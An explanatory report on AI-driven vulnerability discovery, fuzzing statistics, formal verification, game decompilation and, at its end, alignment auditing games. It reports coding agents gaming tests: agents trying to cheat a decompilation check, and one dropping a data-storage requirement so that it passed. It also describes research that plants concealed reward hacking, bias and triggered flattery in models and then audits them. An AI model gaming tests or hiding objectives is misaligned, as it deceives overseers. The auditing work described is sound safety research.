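By 2018, OSS-Fuzz was running about 10 trillion inputs a day on more than 50 projects, according to *STADS* (Böhme, 2018). By November 2024 it had helped developers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects* puts the total in May 2025 at more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects. False reports are rare because each finding starts from an input that made the program fail. Kilian and Ingram (2026), who work at Google, describe the false-positive rate as near zero in *From Finding to Fixing*.

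How much of a program OSS-Fuzz can test depends on its harnesses. With a fixed set of harnesses, coverage (the amount of code the inputs have run) rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of time. Böhme and Falk (2020) ran into the same slowdown while preparing *Fuzzing*, their study of how much effort further discovery takes. When they started a fuzzer from the inputs that OSS-Fuzz projects had saved, it often stopped reaching new code almost at once, so they had to delete those inputs to measure any progress.

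A new harness can let a fuzzer reach code that it would never reach by running the existing harnesses for longer. Google began using language models to write harnesses in 2023. The Hacker News (2024) reported that by November 2024 these harnesses had added more than 370,000 lines of covered code across 272 C and C++ projects and exposed 26 vulnerabilities. One of the 26 had probably been in OpenSSL for two decades, and Google said that no existing harness written by a human could have found it. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* reports that another OpenSSL flaw, of low severity, lasted 25 years and was found only after someone repaired a broken harness.

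Flaws can also survive in code that a fuzzer has already run. For example, a line that divides one number by another fails only when the second number is zero. Google said that old bugs go undiscovered partly because covering a line doesn't guarantee that the function around it is free of bugs.

### Agents that read the code

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes Google's agent Big Sleep as a language model that plans a search over many steps, using a code browser, a debugger and a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs). It can therefore read a function, identify a possible mistake and run a test to check, instead of depending on random inputs. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, notes that Big Sleep reported previously unknown flaws in real software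 as early as 2024.

Anthropic has searched on a much larger scale with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners in April 2026. By 22 May the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model rated 6,202 of these as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real but only 62.4 per cent to be both real and of high or critical severity, so more than a quarter of the flaws they checked were real but less severe than the model had rated them.

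The search has continued with later models of the same class. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates on its public dashboard. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 per cent. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because Anthropic gives priority to the most severe findings. The confirmed flaws also include some that others had already reported, and some that the developers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach.

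About 50 of Anthropic's partners also found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software within roughly a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That is more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

High precision no longer requires a restricted model. Lbath and colleagues cite an October 2026 test in which a published search tool ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. On one company's production code, 94.5 per cent of the bugs the tool reported were real.

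After the 2025 competition, the Fuzzing Brain team, which had finished fourth, reported 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects. By the team's own count in FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance*, developers confirmed 43 of them and fixed 36, and fewer than 5 per cent were false. Other people had trouble running the finalists' systems because each team had built its own infrastructure around cloud services. *OSS-CRS* (2026) presents a platform that runs the systems locally, with a fixed budget for each. It also passes useful inputs, suspected bugs, proofs and patches between them, so that a user can combine the methods of several teams.

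### What maintainers receive

In 2025, many of the AI-written reports sent to open-source projects were worthless. According to Lbath and colleagues, about 5 per cent of the reports to curl that year were valid. By October 2026, curl's lead developer was describing a high volume of high-quality reports, mostly about flaws of low or medium severity. The maintainers of the encryption library wolfSSL confirmed 97 per cent of the reports they counted.

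Kilian and Ingram still complain that purely agent-based scanners often produce many false reports, and that running the best models continuously over large projects costs more than most projects can afford. Google has an interest in this comparison because it runs OSS-Fuzz, but other developers also describe heavy filtering. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

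Checking and repairing the findings now takes longer than producing them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that the scarce resource has become the time of maintainers, who must review each report, write or check a patch and release it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Lbath and colleagues compared how many reports from different programmes had led to a fix:

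| Programme | Reports | Share fixed | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | 87 | 94% | October 2026 |
| OSS-Fuzz | 23,907 | 71% | within 90 days of each report |
| Fuzzing Brain | 62 | 58% | February 2026 |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | 1,871 | 25% | November 2026 |
| Patch the Planet (Trail of Bits) | 2,118 | 24% | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, sent without review | 3,216 | 5% | November 2026 |

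Among the programmes that reported to outside maintainers, those that sent a few selected reports did much better than those that sent reports in bulk. OSS-Fuzz did well despite sending thousands, but it is built into the workflow of the projects that enrol in it. However, the programmes also differ in the severity of the flaws, the projects affected and the time developers have had to respond. Low fix rates for bulk reports also predate language models. Syzbot, an automatic fuzzer for the Linux kernel, sent 8,387 reports between 2019 and 2023, and developers fixed 26 per cent of them within 90 days.

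By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of fixes for 629. The low share of fixes doesn't mean that the reports were wrong, and the other flaws may still be in the software.

### Estimating what a search has missed

A fuzzer may run for a week and find no vulnerability. Böhme compares the tester's problem to that of ecologists collecting insects in a rainforest, who never catch every species but can estimate from their catch how likely the next insect is to belong to a new one. In his framework, each test input corresponds to an insect, and a "species" is any behaviour the tester wants to distinguish, such as the path an input takes through the program.

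The simplest estimate is named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once (the singletons) and n is the number of inputs so far, then:

```
chance that the next input shows a new species ≈ f₁ / n
```

To see why, pick one of the n inputs at random and pretend it came last. It would have produced a new species only if no other input had produced that species, meaning the species is a singleton. This is true of f₁ of the n inputs. So if a million inputs have produced five paths that occurred only once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about five in a million.

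The estimate also gives an upper bound on the chance of a first crash. If the tester counts a crash as its own species, a first crash is one way to discover a new species, so it can't be more likely than discovering any new species.

A simpler rule, the rule of three, applies when the tester counts only crashes and has seen none. With no singletons, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. If each input has a probability p of causing a crash, the probability that n independent inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n inputs without a crash, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 3/n. For a million inputs, that limit is about three in a million.

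Both calculations assume that future inputs come from the same source as past ones. Coverage-guided fuzzers don't fully meet this assumption, because they build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, running the fuzzer AFL for a total of 8.2 months. He found that the errors were reasonably small and shrank as AFL ran more inputs.

The assumption fails when an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. At 10 trillion inputs a day shared among 50 projects, each project would get about 200 billion. After one day without a crash, the rule of three would put the chance of a crash at no more than about 1.5 in 100 billion per input. Suppose the program contains a flaw behind a check for one exact eight-byte value. A random guess passes that check about once in 18 quintillion tries, which is hundreds of millions of times less likely than the limit,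 so the day without a crash is no evidence against the flaw. Someone who reads the code can enter the right value on the first attempt. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore restricts the guarantee to attackers who have similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's.

The formulas also don't give the number of flaws. A remaining chance of five in a million could come from one flaw triggered by five inputs in a million, or from 5,000 flaws each triggered by one input in a billion. Ecologists have other methods for estimating the total number of species, and Böhme applies one of them to program behaviour, but that estimate also covers only what the fuzzer can reach.

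### Why each new flaw costs more

Böhme and Falk measured how discovery grows with effort. They ran the fuzzers AFL and LibFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. To estimate the effect of adding machines, they divided the running time by the number of machines, so six hours on one machine counted as 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly, which makes the results optimistic.

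With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in half the time, but finding additional flaws in the same time takes many more machines. Böhme and Falk found that each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new discoveries, whether they counted crashes, known vulnerabilities or newly covered code. In their hypothetical example, Google finds no new bugs with 25,000 machines in a month, then finds five critical ones with 2.5 million. After Google fixes those, an attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines should expect to find only about five more.

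A simple model explains the pattern. A fuzzer will probably need to run about a million inputs to find a flaw that one input in a million triggers. If the program also has a flaw that one input in two million triggers, another at one in four million, and so on, then each doubling of the number of inputs lets the fuzzer find roughly one more flaw. The law depends on this spread of difficulties, and Böhme and Falk note that it would fail if only one flaw remained or if all the flaws were equally hard to find.

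The data also contain exceptions in both directions. For Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. For the XML library libxml2, the fuzzer unexpectedly began finding new code faster late in the search. Böhme and Falk extended that search to three months and found two phases, each with its own steady gain per doubling. The fuzzer may have got past an obstacle and reached a new part of the program. An estimate of the remaining code made during the first phase would have been too low.

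When Böhme and Falk asked other researchers for comments, several objected that how hard a flaw is to find depends on the search method. For example, a fuzzer given the grammar of a file format covers more code in a fraction of the computing time. The law describes the effect of running more of the same random search.

### Whether agents escape the rising cost

An agent that reads code may find a flaw behind a check for a specific eight-byte value as easily as any other, because the value is written in the program. Flaws that are almost impossible for a fuzzer to find may be easy for an agent, which would explain how agents found so much in code that fuzzers had already tested for years. But agents may also slow down, as fuzzers do, once they have found the flaws that are easy for them.

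The best evidence so far comes from *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven models 12 components of Windows to search, with no hint of where any flaw might be. Like the machines of 2016, the agents received compiled programs without source code, though they had a tool that translates machine instructions into a more readable form. For each flaw, an agent had to submit a program that crashed Windows. A separate system reran each submission on fresh machines, and a language model judged whether the stated cause was right. Of 334 reports, 58 failed these checks and 28 were duplicates.

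Each agent could write three million tokens (pieces of words) per component. The table shows how many new flaws three of the models found in each successive million, across all 12 components:

| Model | First million | Second million | Third million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 |

If discoveries grew with the logarithm of effort, as they do for fuzzers, the third million would have brought about 58 per cent as many flaws as the second. GPT-6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, would have found about 13 flaws in the third million, but it found 43, more than in the second. Grok and DeepSeek would have found about four each but found fewer, so they slowed down at least as sharply as a fuzzer would.

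GPT-6 Sol's result comes from one search of each component. Kim and colleagues ran the first two million tokens three times with this model, which averaged 46 new flaws in the first million and 24 in the second, but they ran the third million only once. Of the 116 flaws the model found, 99 were in three components that read disk images, so it may have found an area with many similar flaws, much as the fuzzer did in libxml2. Three million tokens is also a short search by OSS-Fuzz's standards, and nobody has published a comparable curve for a search lasting months.

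When an agent reports no flaw in a piece of code, that is also only weak evidence that the code is sound. Kim and colleagues took 110 cases in which a model had found a previously unknown flaw, and checked whether any other model had looked at the same function after spending no more tokens than the one that found it. In 77 of these cases, another model had looked at the function but never reported a flaw there. A fuzzer's n clean runs at least support a bound on the failure rate, such as "at most 3/n", but there is no similar formula for a function that a model has read once.

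Repeated runs of the same agent do allow a rough estimate of how many new findings another run would add, because they are draws from the same source. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), of the security company Snyk, ran language models five times on the same JavaScript code with the same instructions and compared the results with those of Snyk's own static analyser. The models made 161 distinct findings that the analyser had not, and 80 of these appeared in only one of the five runs. That is an average of 16 per run, so by the Good–Turing argument a sixth run would add roughly 16 more. Some of these findings may be false alarms. Claude was much more consistent on findings that the analyser had also made, with 134 of 158 appearing in all five runs.

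Even a perfect estimate of this kind would cover only the flaws that one model could find with one set of instructions. If Mozilla had run Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox until the model found no new flaws, the estimate of remaining flaws would have been close to zero, but Mythos Preview might still have found many more.

### Signs of depletion

Some practitioners expect the surge of discoveries to end once agents have gone through existing code. Lbath and colleagues looked for signs of this in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. New records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, and the monthly number was still rising in October. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder. AI systems probably found more than that, since most records don't mention any tool, but nobody knows how much of the increase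 is due to AI.

Old flaws are more informative because they have survived earlier searches. In code that Lbath and colleagues could date, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often between July and October 2026 as in 2025. Most of this increase follows the general rise in reports, but old flaws also made up a larger share. Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that the supply of flaws is running out. Their measure covers most records for the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3 per cent of the rest, so it could miss a decline in particular programs. One older study found no clear depletion in mature software, while another found that discoveries of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD declined after years of audits.

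Another possible sign of how many flaws remain is how often separate searchers find the same one. If two independent searchers each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, each has found half of the other's, so a reasonable estimate for the total within their reach is 200. If they share only five, the estimate is 2,000. Before language models, one estimate was that other people rediscovered about 5.7 per cent of privately held flaws each year. Lbath and colleagues describe a recent case in which three parties reported the same flaw in PHP within six weeks, and Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. These cases suggest that overlap is increasing, but nobody has measured by how much. Agents built on similar models may also find and miss the same flaws. Their findings would then overlap heavily even if many flaws remained, and the estimate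 of the total would be too low.

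## Software that has been accounted for completely

If a proof covers every input, there is no need to estimate how many flaws a search has missed. People have produced such proofs for some programs and other kinds of complete account for others, and by late 2026 AI systems were doing much of this work. The machines in DARPA's competitions found flaws without fully accounting for any program, but that doesn't mean machines are unable to do so.

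A "complete" account of a program can mean several things. For a program that sorts a list of names, it could be a proof that the program meets a stated specification, such as returning the same names in alphabetical order for every list it receives. It could also be a reconstruction, which is new source code that behaves exactly as the original does, mistakes included. Or it could be an explanation, which a person can follow, of what each part does and why it is there. Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A copy of the program's file behaves exactly as the original does but explains nothing, and a program can meet its specification even if nobody remembers why much of its code is there.

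### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake there can undermine every other program on the computer. seL4 is a very small kernel. It passes messages between programs, controls which memory each program may use, and leaves most other work, such as running devices, to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that its code does what its specification requires. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language. Wireshark, which appeared in the AI Cyber Challenge, is more than 500 times as long.

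The team described the kernel at three levels of detail:

- The abstract specification states what each system call does, but not how.
- The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team wrote it as a prototype in the programming language Haskell, then translated it automatically for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs step by step.
- The C code is the kernel that actually runs. Programmers wrote it by hand so that it would be fast.

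The theorem is that each level refines the one above it, meaning that it never does anything the level above doesn't allow. To prove this, the team had to establish the following for every step the kernel can take:

```
if    the code can go from state s to state s′
and   s corresponds to the abstract state σ
then  the specification allows a step from σ
      to some state σ′ that corresponds to s′
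```

If the specification and the C code start in corresponding states and every step preserves the correspondence, their states still correspond after any number of steps. Suppose a program changes the priority of a thread, one of the tasks that take turns on the processor. The specification can state the effect in one line. The C function also has to remove the thread from the queue for its old priority and, if the thread can still run, add it to the queue for the new one. The proof has to show that the two states still correspond after these pointer updates.

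Klein and colleagues also assumed that programs running on the kernel could do anything to the memory they can reach, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. Within the proof's assumptions, the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop, and no program can subvert it with a malformed request. The proof also establishes how the kernel responds to every call, so it is an exhaustive analysis at the specification's level of detail.

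### Twenty person-years and 460 faults

The seL4 proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into reusable tools and 11 into work specific to seL4. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. NICTA (2009), the Australian institute that ran the project, gave the cost as $6 million.

Most of the work went into invariants, statements that must be true before and after every system call. For example, the kernel might keep its queues as lists in which each entry points to both of its neighbours, and one invariant would be that these pointers always agree. The proof would have to cover the whole kernel, not just the functions that handle queues, because a stray write anywhere could break a list. The team proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depended on one another, and this made the kernel laborious to change. One new feature affected less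 than 5 per cent of the code but broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original effort.

Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the proof of that code began in earnest. The proof exposed another 144. None of these was a deep error in an algorithm, and many were typos, but a large number could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. For example, the hardware returned 0xFF when no interrupt was waiting, but one line of code checked for zero instead. NICTA's total of 460 faults also includes about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification.

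The faults in the specification bear on an objection that Klein and colleagues raise. A cynic might say that such a proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They accept this, because code that shares a mistake with its specification still corresponds to it, although proving things about the specification can expose mistakes. They reply that people can check the specification more easily than the code, because it uses simpler concepts and is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation.

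The specification and the invariants therefore also provide part of an explanation. For instance, the kernel makes only one quick pointer test before it deletes an object. This is safe because a chain of invariants implies that, if the test succeeds, nothing else in the system can still refer to the object. But the seL4 team designed the kernel with the proof in mind and understood the kernel before proving anything, whereas someone who receives an unfamiliar binary starts without that understanding.

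The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware worked correctly, and it left out 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. The team later proved that the binary also matches the specification, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, this proof covers only some types of processor. The team also proved that the specification implies strong security properties, but the seL4 project warns that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties don't capture.

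Random testing can independently check whether such proofs work in practice. The seL4 project quotes researchers who spent six processor-years testing CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, on randomly generated programs. As of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested for which they could find no incorrect output code.

### Proofs written by AI systems

People wrote seL4's proof by hand. A language model can attempt the same work at little risk, because the proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. *PROMISE* (2026) tests models on 223 theorems from seL4 and, as a further safeguard, counts a proof only if Isabelle still accepts the whole theory around it.

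This kind of work was hard for general-purpose models in late 2025. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example of a seL4 theorem they failed to prove. On *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of proof tasks about systems software in the programming language Rust, GPT-5 with a custom agent solved 56 per cent of the tasks at 52 cents each. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more often, but its cost averaged up to $52 per task, depending on the setting. It stopped one attempt without a proof after it had cost more than $500.

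In February 2026, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) described a model that wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for one stage of a compiler. Experts had needed several months for a comparable proof of 4,200 lines. By September, in *Djinnlang* (2026), a person could write only the specification and leave the program and the proof to a model. The specification for a Sudoku solver was 70 lines long. To meet it, GPT-6 Astra wrote 76 lines of code and 348 lines of proof, while Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 303 lines of code and 929 lines of proof. Implementing, proving and optimising three small programs cost $1,026 and took 21 hours with Claude, and cost about $47 and took 33 minutes with GPT-6 Astra.

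Others have worked on software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the formal-methods company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the researchers automatically converted the existing fuzzing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the compiled program fail.

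The proofs came to about 180 million lines, including about 600,000 for one binary of 18,000 instructions. If that length is typical, Claude covered about 300 binaries, or two to three per library. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the same total, but *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. Printed like seL4's proof, 180 million lines would make a stack about 450 metres high. The proofs are for a checker to read and are of little use as explanations.

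Unlike a clean fuzzing run, a proof rules out the kinds of crash it covers for every input in its scope, including inputs a fuzzer would almost never try. The work also found hundreds of flaws that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat, and Claude prepared fixes for them.

This is still targeted analysis for most of the libraries. The proofs cover only whether anything fails in the code that a fuzzing test can reach. They also apply to binaries for RISC-V, a processor design much less common than the x86 design in most personal computers. An x86 machine runs a different binary, and a compiler could have introduced an error there. In one case Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines the format. That is closer to what the seL4 team did.

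The security company Zellic and its partner V12 released a proof for an x86 binary that covers everything a Linux process does from start to finish, including the standard C library code built into the binary. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The companies combined AI models with expert guidance. Because the proof is about the binary, nobody has to trust the compiler, and the same tools can handle programs written in many languages.

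All of this relies on the proof checkers, which are also programs and can have bugs. In August 2026, the developers of Lean, a widely used checker, published two reports on bugs of the kind that could let it accept a false proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent, under heavy supervision by the researcher Joachim Breitner. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker but not in the compiler that builds it. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm, so a compiler bug would now have to affect both versions to go unnoticed.

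### Choosing what to prove

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that deciding what to prove is the difficult part now that proofs are easier to produce. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Every user wants this property, but a program that compresses nothing and leaves files unchanged in both directions also has it. Lorica also reports that a coding agent once made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The result passed every test, and a proof would have caught the problem only if someone had written the requirement down.

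A proof can also be about something other than the actual software. Tolmach and Klaus describe how an engineer at Anthropic had Claude restate a software library in Lean and look for errors, which led to 16 sets of fixes. The bugs were real, but a proof about the restated version applies to the library only where the two agree. Working directly on the binary, as Zellic does, reduces this risk, though the researchers still need an accurate model of the processor.

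So AI systems can now produce complete accounts in the first sense, if someone supplies the right specification. Most existing software has no such specification, and the systems that repaired flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge also had to work without one.

### Rebuilding games byte by byte

Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games don't need a specification, because they have the finished game. In matching decompilation, they look for source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original. They usually work on one function at a time:

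1. Read the function's machine instructions.
2. Write C code that seems to do the same thing.
3. Compile it with the compiler and settings that the game's developers used.
4. Compare the result with the original, byte by byte.
5. If any byte differs, change the code and try again.

The last step used to take most of the time. Two pieces of code can behave identically but compile to different instructions, so volunteers spent hours adjusting a single function. According to gambiconf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?*, they still finished some whole games, including Super Mario 64, before AI could help much.

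Language models have greatly sped this up. Willison describes a project on the game Snowboard Kids 2, in which the share of matched code rose from 20 to 25 per cent between 3 September and 17 November 2025. The developer then let Claude Code run unattended in a loop, and the share reached 45 per cent by 2 December. This was about 20 times the earlier rate, although the script gave the agent the simplest functions first. Models have since become much better at reading binaries. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88 per cent of the reverse-engineering tasks in SRE-Bench at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

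On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, a site that tracked decompilation projects, announced that it was closing. Its administrator, who goes by Encounter, said that even a moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Encounter blamed the closure more on damage to the community than on AI itself. People were copying unfinished projects and having AI complete them, and nobody could keep track of which projects humans were leading. AI had not done all the work, either, as many of the games in the news had five or six years of volunteer work behind them, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*.

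### What the comparison adds

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes how a developer spent three months rebuilding a first-person shooter with AI agents but without an exact check. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009).

In the first month, three agents rewrote functions and a fourth reviewed their work. They got through about 80 per cent of the game, which started, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The new code was very readable but wrong. The agents had invented some logic, left out logic they considered unnecessary, and misjudged how the game arranged its data in memory. Heumann concluded that he had never properly defined "correct", and he added an automatic pass-or-fail test that compared each function with the original. At first, the agents tried to cheat the test. By October,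 99 per cent of the game's functions were present and 83 per cent matched byte for byte. The project used 600 to 700 billion tokens, which cost about €1,200 through subscriptions and would otherwise have cost at least $200,000.

If two binaries contain the same bytes, they do the same thing on the same machine whatever the player does. Comparing the files can therefore show that the programs behave identically on every input, without running either one. Functions that don't match may still behave identically, or they may differ in some rare situation, and no general procedure can decide which.

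Decompiling a game also divides easily into separate tasks. An agent can match one function without understanding the rest of the game, and a matched function doesn't need to be revisited. The percentage of matched bytes measures exactly how much is left. The seL4 proof could be split by function too, but every function in the kernel had to preserve each invariant, so one small feature could take a person-year.

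### What a perfect match leaves unexplained

Source texts that differ in their names and comments can compile to the same instructions. These two functions, for example, do the same calculation:

```
int f(int a, int b)
    { return a - 3 * b; }

int health_left(int health, int hits)
    { return health - 3 * hits; }
```

Both match the original equally well, and so would a version that called the numbers "price" and "coupons". The comparison can't show which names are right, or whether the game's designers had a reason for choosing 3. Matching source code for the circuit program that Driller crashed would have to contain the numbers 15 and 20, but the comparison wouldn't reveal that they were currents. A C file can even match perfectly by including the original instructions as raw numbers, which doesn't explain anything about the program.

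Flaws also survive. If the original game copies a player's name without checking its length, the matching source code must do the same, because adding the check would change the compiled bytes. Koebler notes that speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, decompile them to look for glitches to exploit. They still have to find those glitches in the rebuilt code.

Readable source code makes it easier to find things. gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes how Claude Code came across a hidden feature that had gone unnoticed for 25 years in a 2001 Game Boy Advance game, when the project had matched 51 per cent of the game's code. But somebody has to read the code and ask what it is for, and many of the new projects skip this. In VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter complains about people who release instant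 PC versions of games without any idea how the code works. Some of these versions are made by static recompilation, in which a tool mechanically translates the original instructions. The game runs, but nobody can add features to it. Encounter designed decomp.dev's progress counters to motivate volunteers, but said they had turned decompilation into "a hollow numbers game".

### An exact target and a check of the whole program

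The seL4 team and the hobbyists had different aims, but each had an exact target, and a machine could check the entire result against it. The team's target was a specification, and the hobbyists' was the original binary. Isabelle accepts the seL4 theorem only if there is a proof for every step the kernel can take, and a file comparison fails if a single byte differs. The machines in DARPA's competitions had an automatic test for each flaw they proved, but no test could show that they had found every flaw.

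An explanation has no comparable test. Someone has to judge whether it is true and whether it leaves anything out, and Heumann's first month suggests that another AI agent can't always be relied on to do this. His reviewing agent could check changes against the original game, but when the other agents left comments justifying their changes, it tended to accept the comments instead.

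## Automated auditors that look for one hidden behaviour in a model

Unlike seL4 or a decompiled game, a trained neural network has no exact target to check an analysis against. Researchers who want to know whether auditors could find a hidden behaviour in a model therefore have to plant one. For example, they might train a language model to favour Russia's interests in policy discussions and not to admit doing so. They then give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. Researchers call this an auditing game.

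Auditing games are the closest counterpart in AI research to DARPA's competitions. The organisers plant a behaviour in a model, much as DARPA's organisers planted vulnerabilities in software, so they can tell when the auditors miss it. The auditors practise question-driven interpretability, which means studying a network's internals or behaviour to answer one stated question about it, and they can win without explaining anything else about the network.

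*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an influential early auditing game. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (earning high scores in training in ways its designers didn't intend) and to conceal this objective. Four human teams with different access to the model investigated it, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People can't repeat the game once they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for good statistics, but researchers can start an AI agent afresh as often as they like.

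### From one neuron to a hidden goal

MAIA (2024) was an early agent of this kind for vision networks. It could write its own experiments as code, and its interface became the basis for the system in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025). *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses a version of MAIA to identify what a single neuron or feature responds to. The agent looks at the images that activate the neuron most and forms a hypothesis. It then generates new images or edits old ones, and checks whether the activation changes as expected. If a neuron responds to photographs of dogs on grass, for instance, the agent could remove the dog and see whether the neuron still responds. It must give its answer after 25 rounds.

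Later agents look for a behaviour of the whole model. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three. The first is an investigator that can chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In the game from Marks and colleagues, it found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of single runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

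If the runs were independent, at least one of four would succeed about 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and at least one of ten about 75 per cent of the time. The combining agent also has to recognise which run was right. This is easy when fuzzers pool their results, because the successful run produces a crash, but auditing agents return competing hypotheses, and several may sound plausible. Anthropic also developed and tested the investigator on the same game, so the success rate might be lower on other models.

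The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has named. In 88 per cent of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent looks for anything concerning by holding hundreds of conversations at once. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench contains 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, some of the models praise everything a user shows them, but only if the user is a researcher at Anthropic.

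Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 sample conversations that demonstrate it. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents that describe PRISM-4 as behaving that way. At first, the document-trained models revealed the behaviour on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and the conversation-trained models on about 9 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained all the models to conceal it, using a milder method for half and a stronger one for the rest. The stronger method reduced the rates to about 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

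The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target in every setup and had one additional tool in most. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if a language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. With 13 setups and 16 runs per model, there were more than 11,600 audits.

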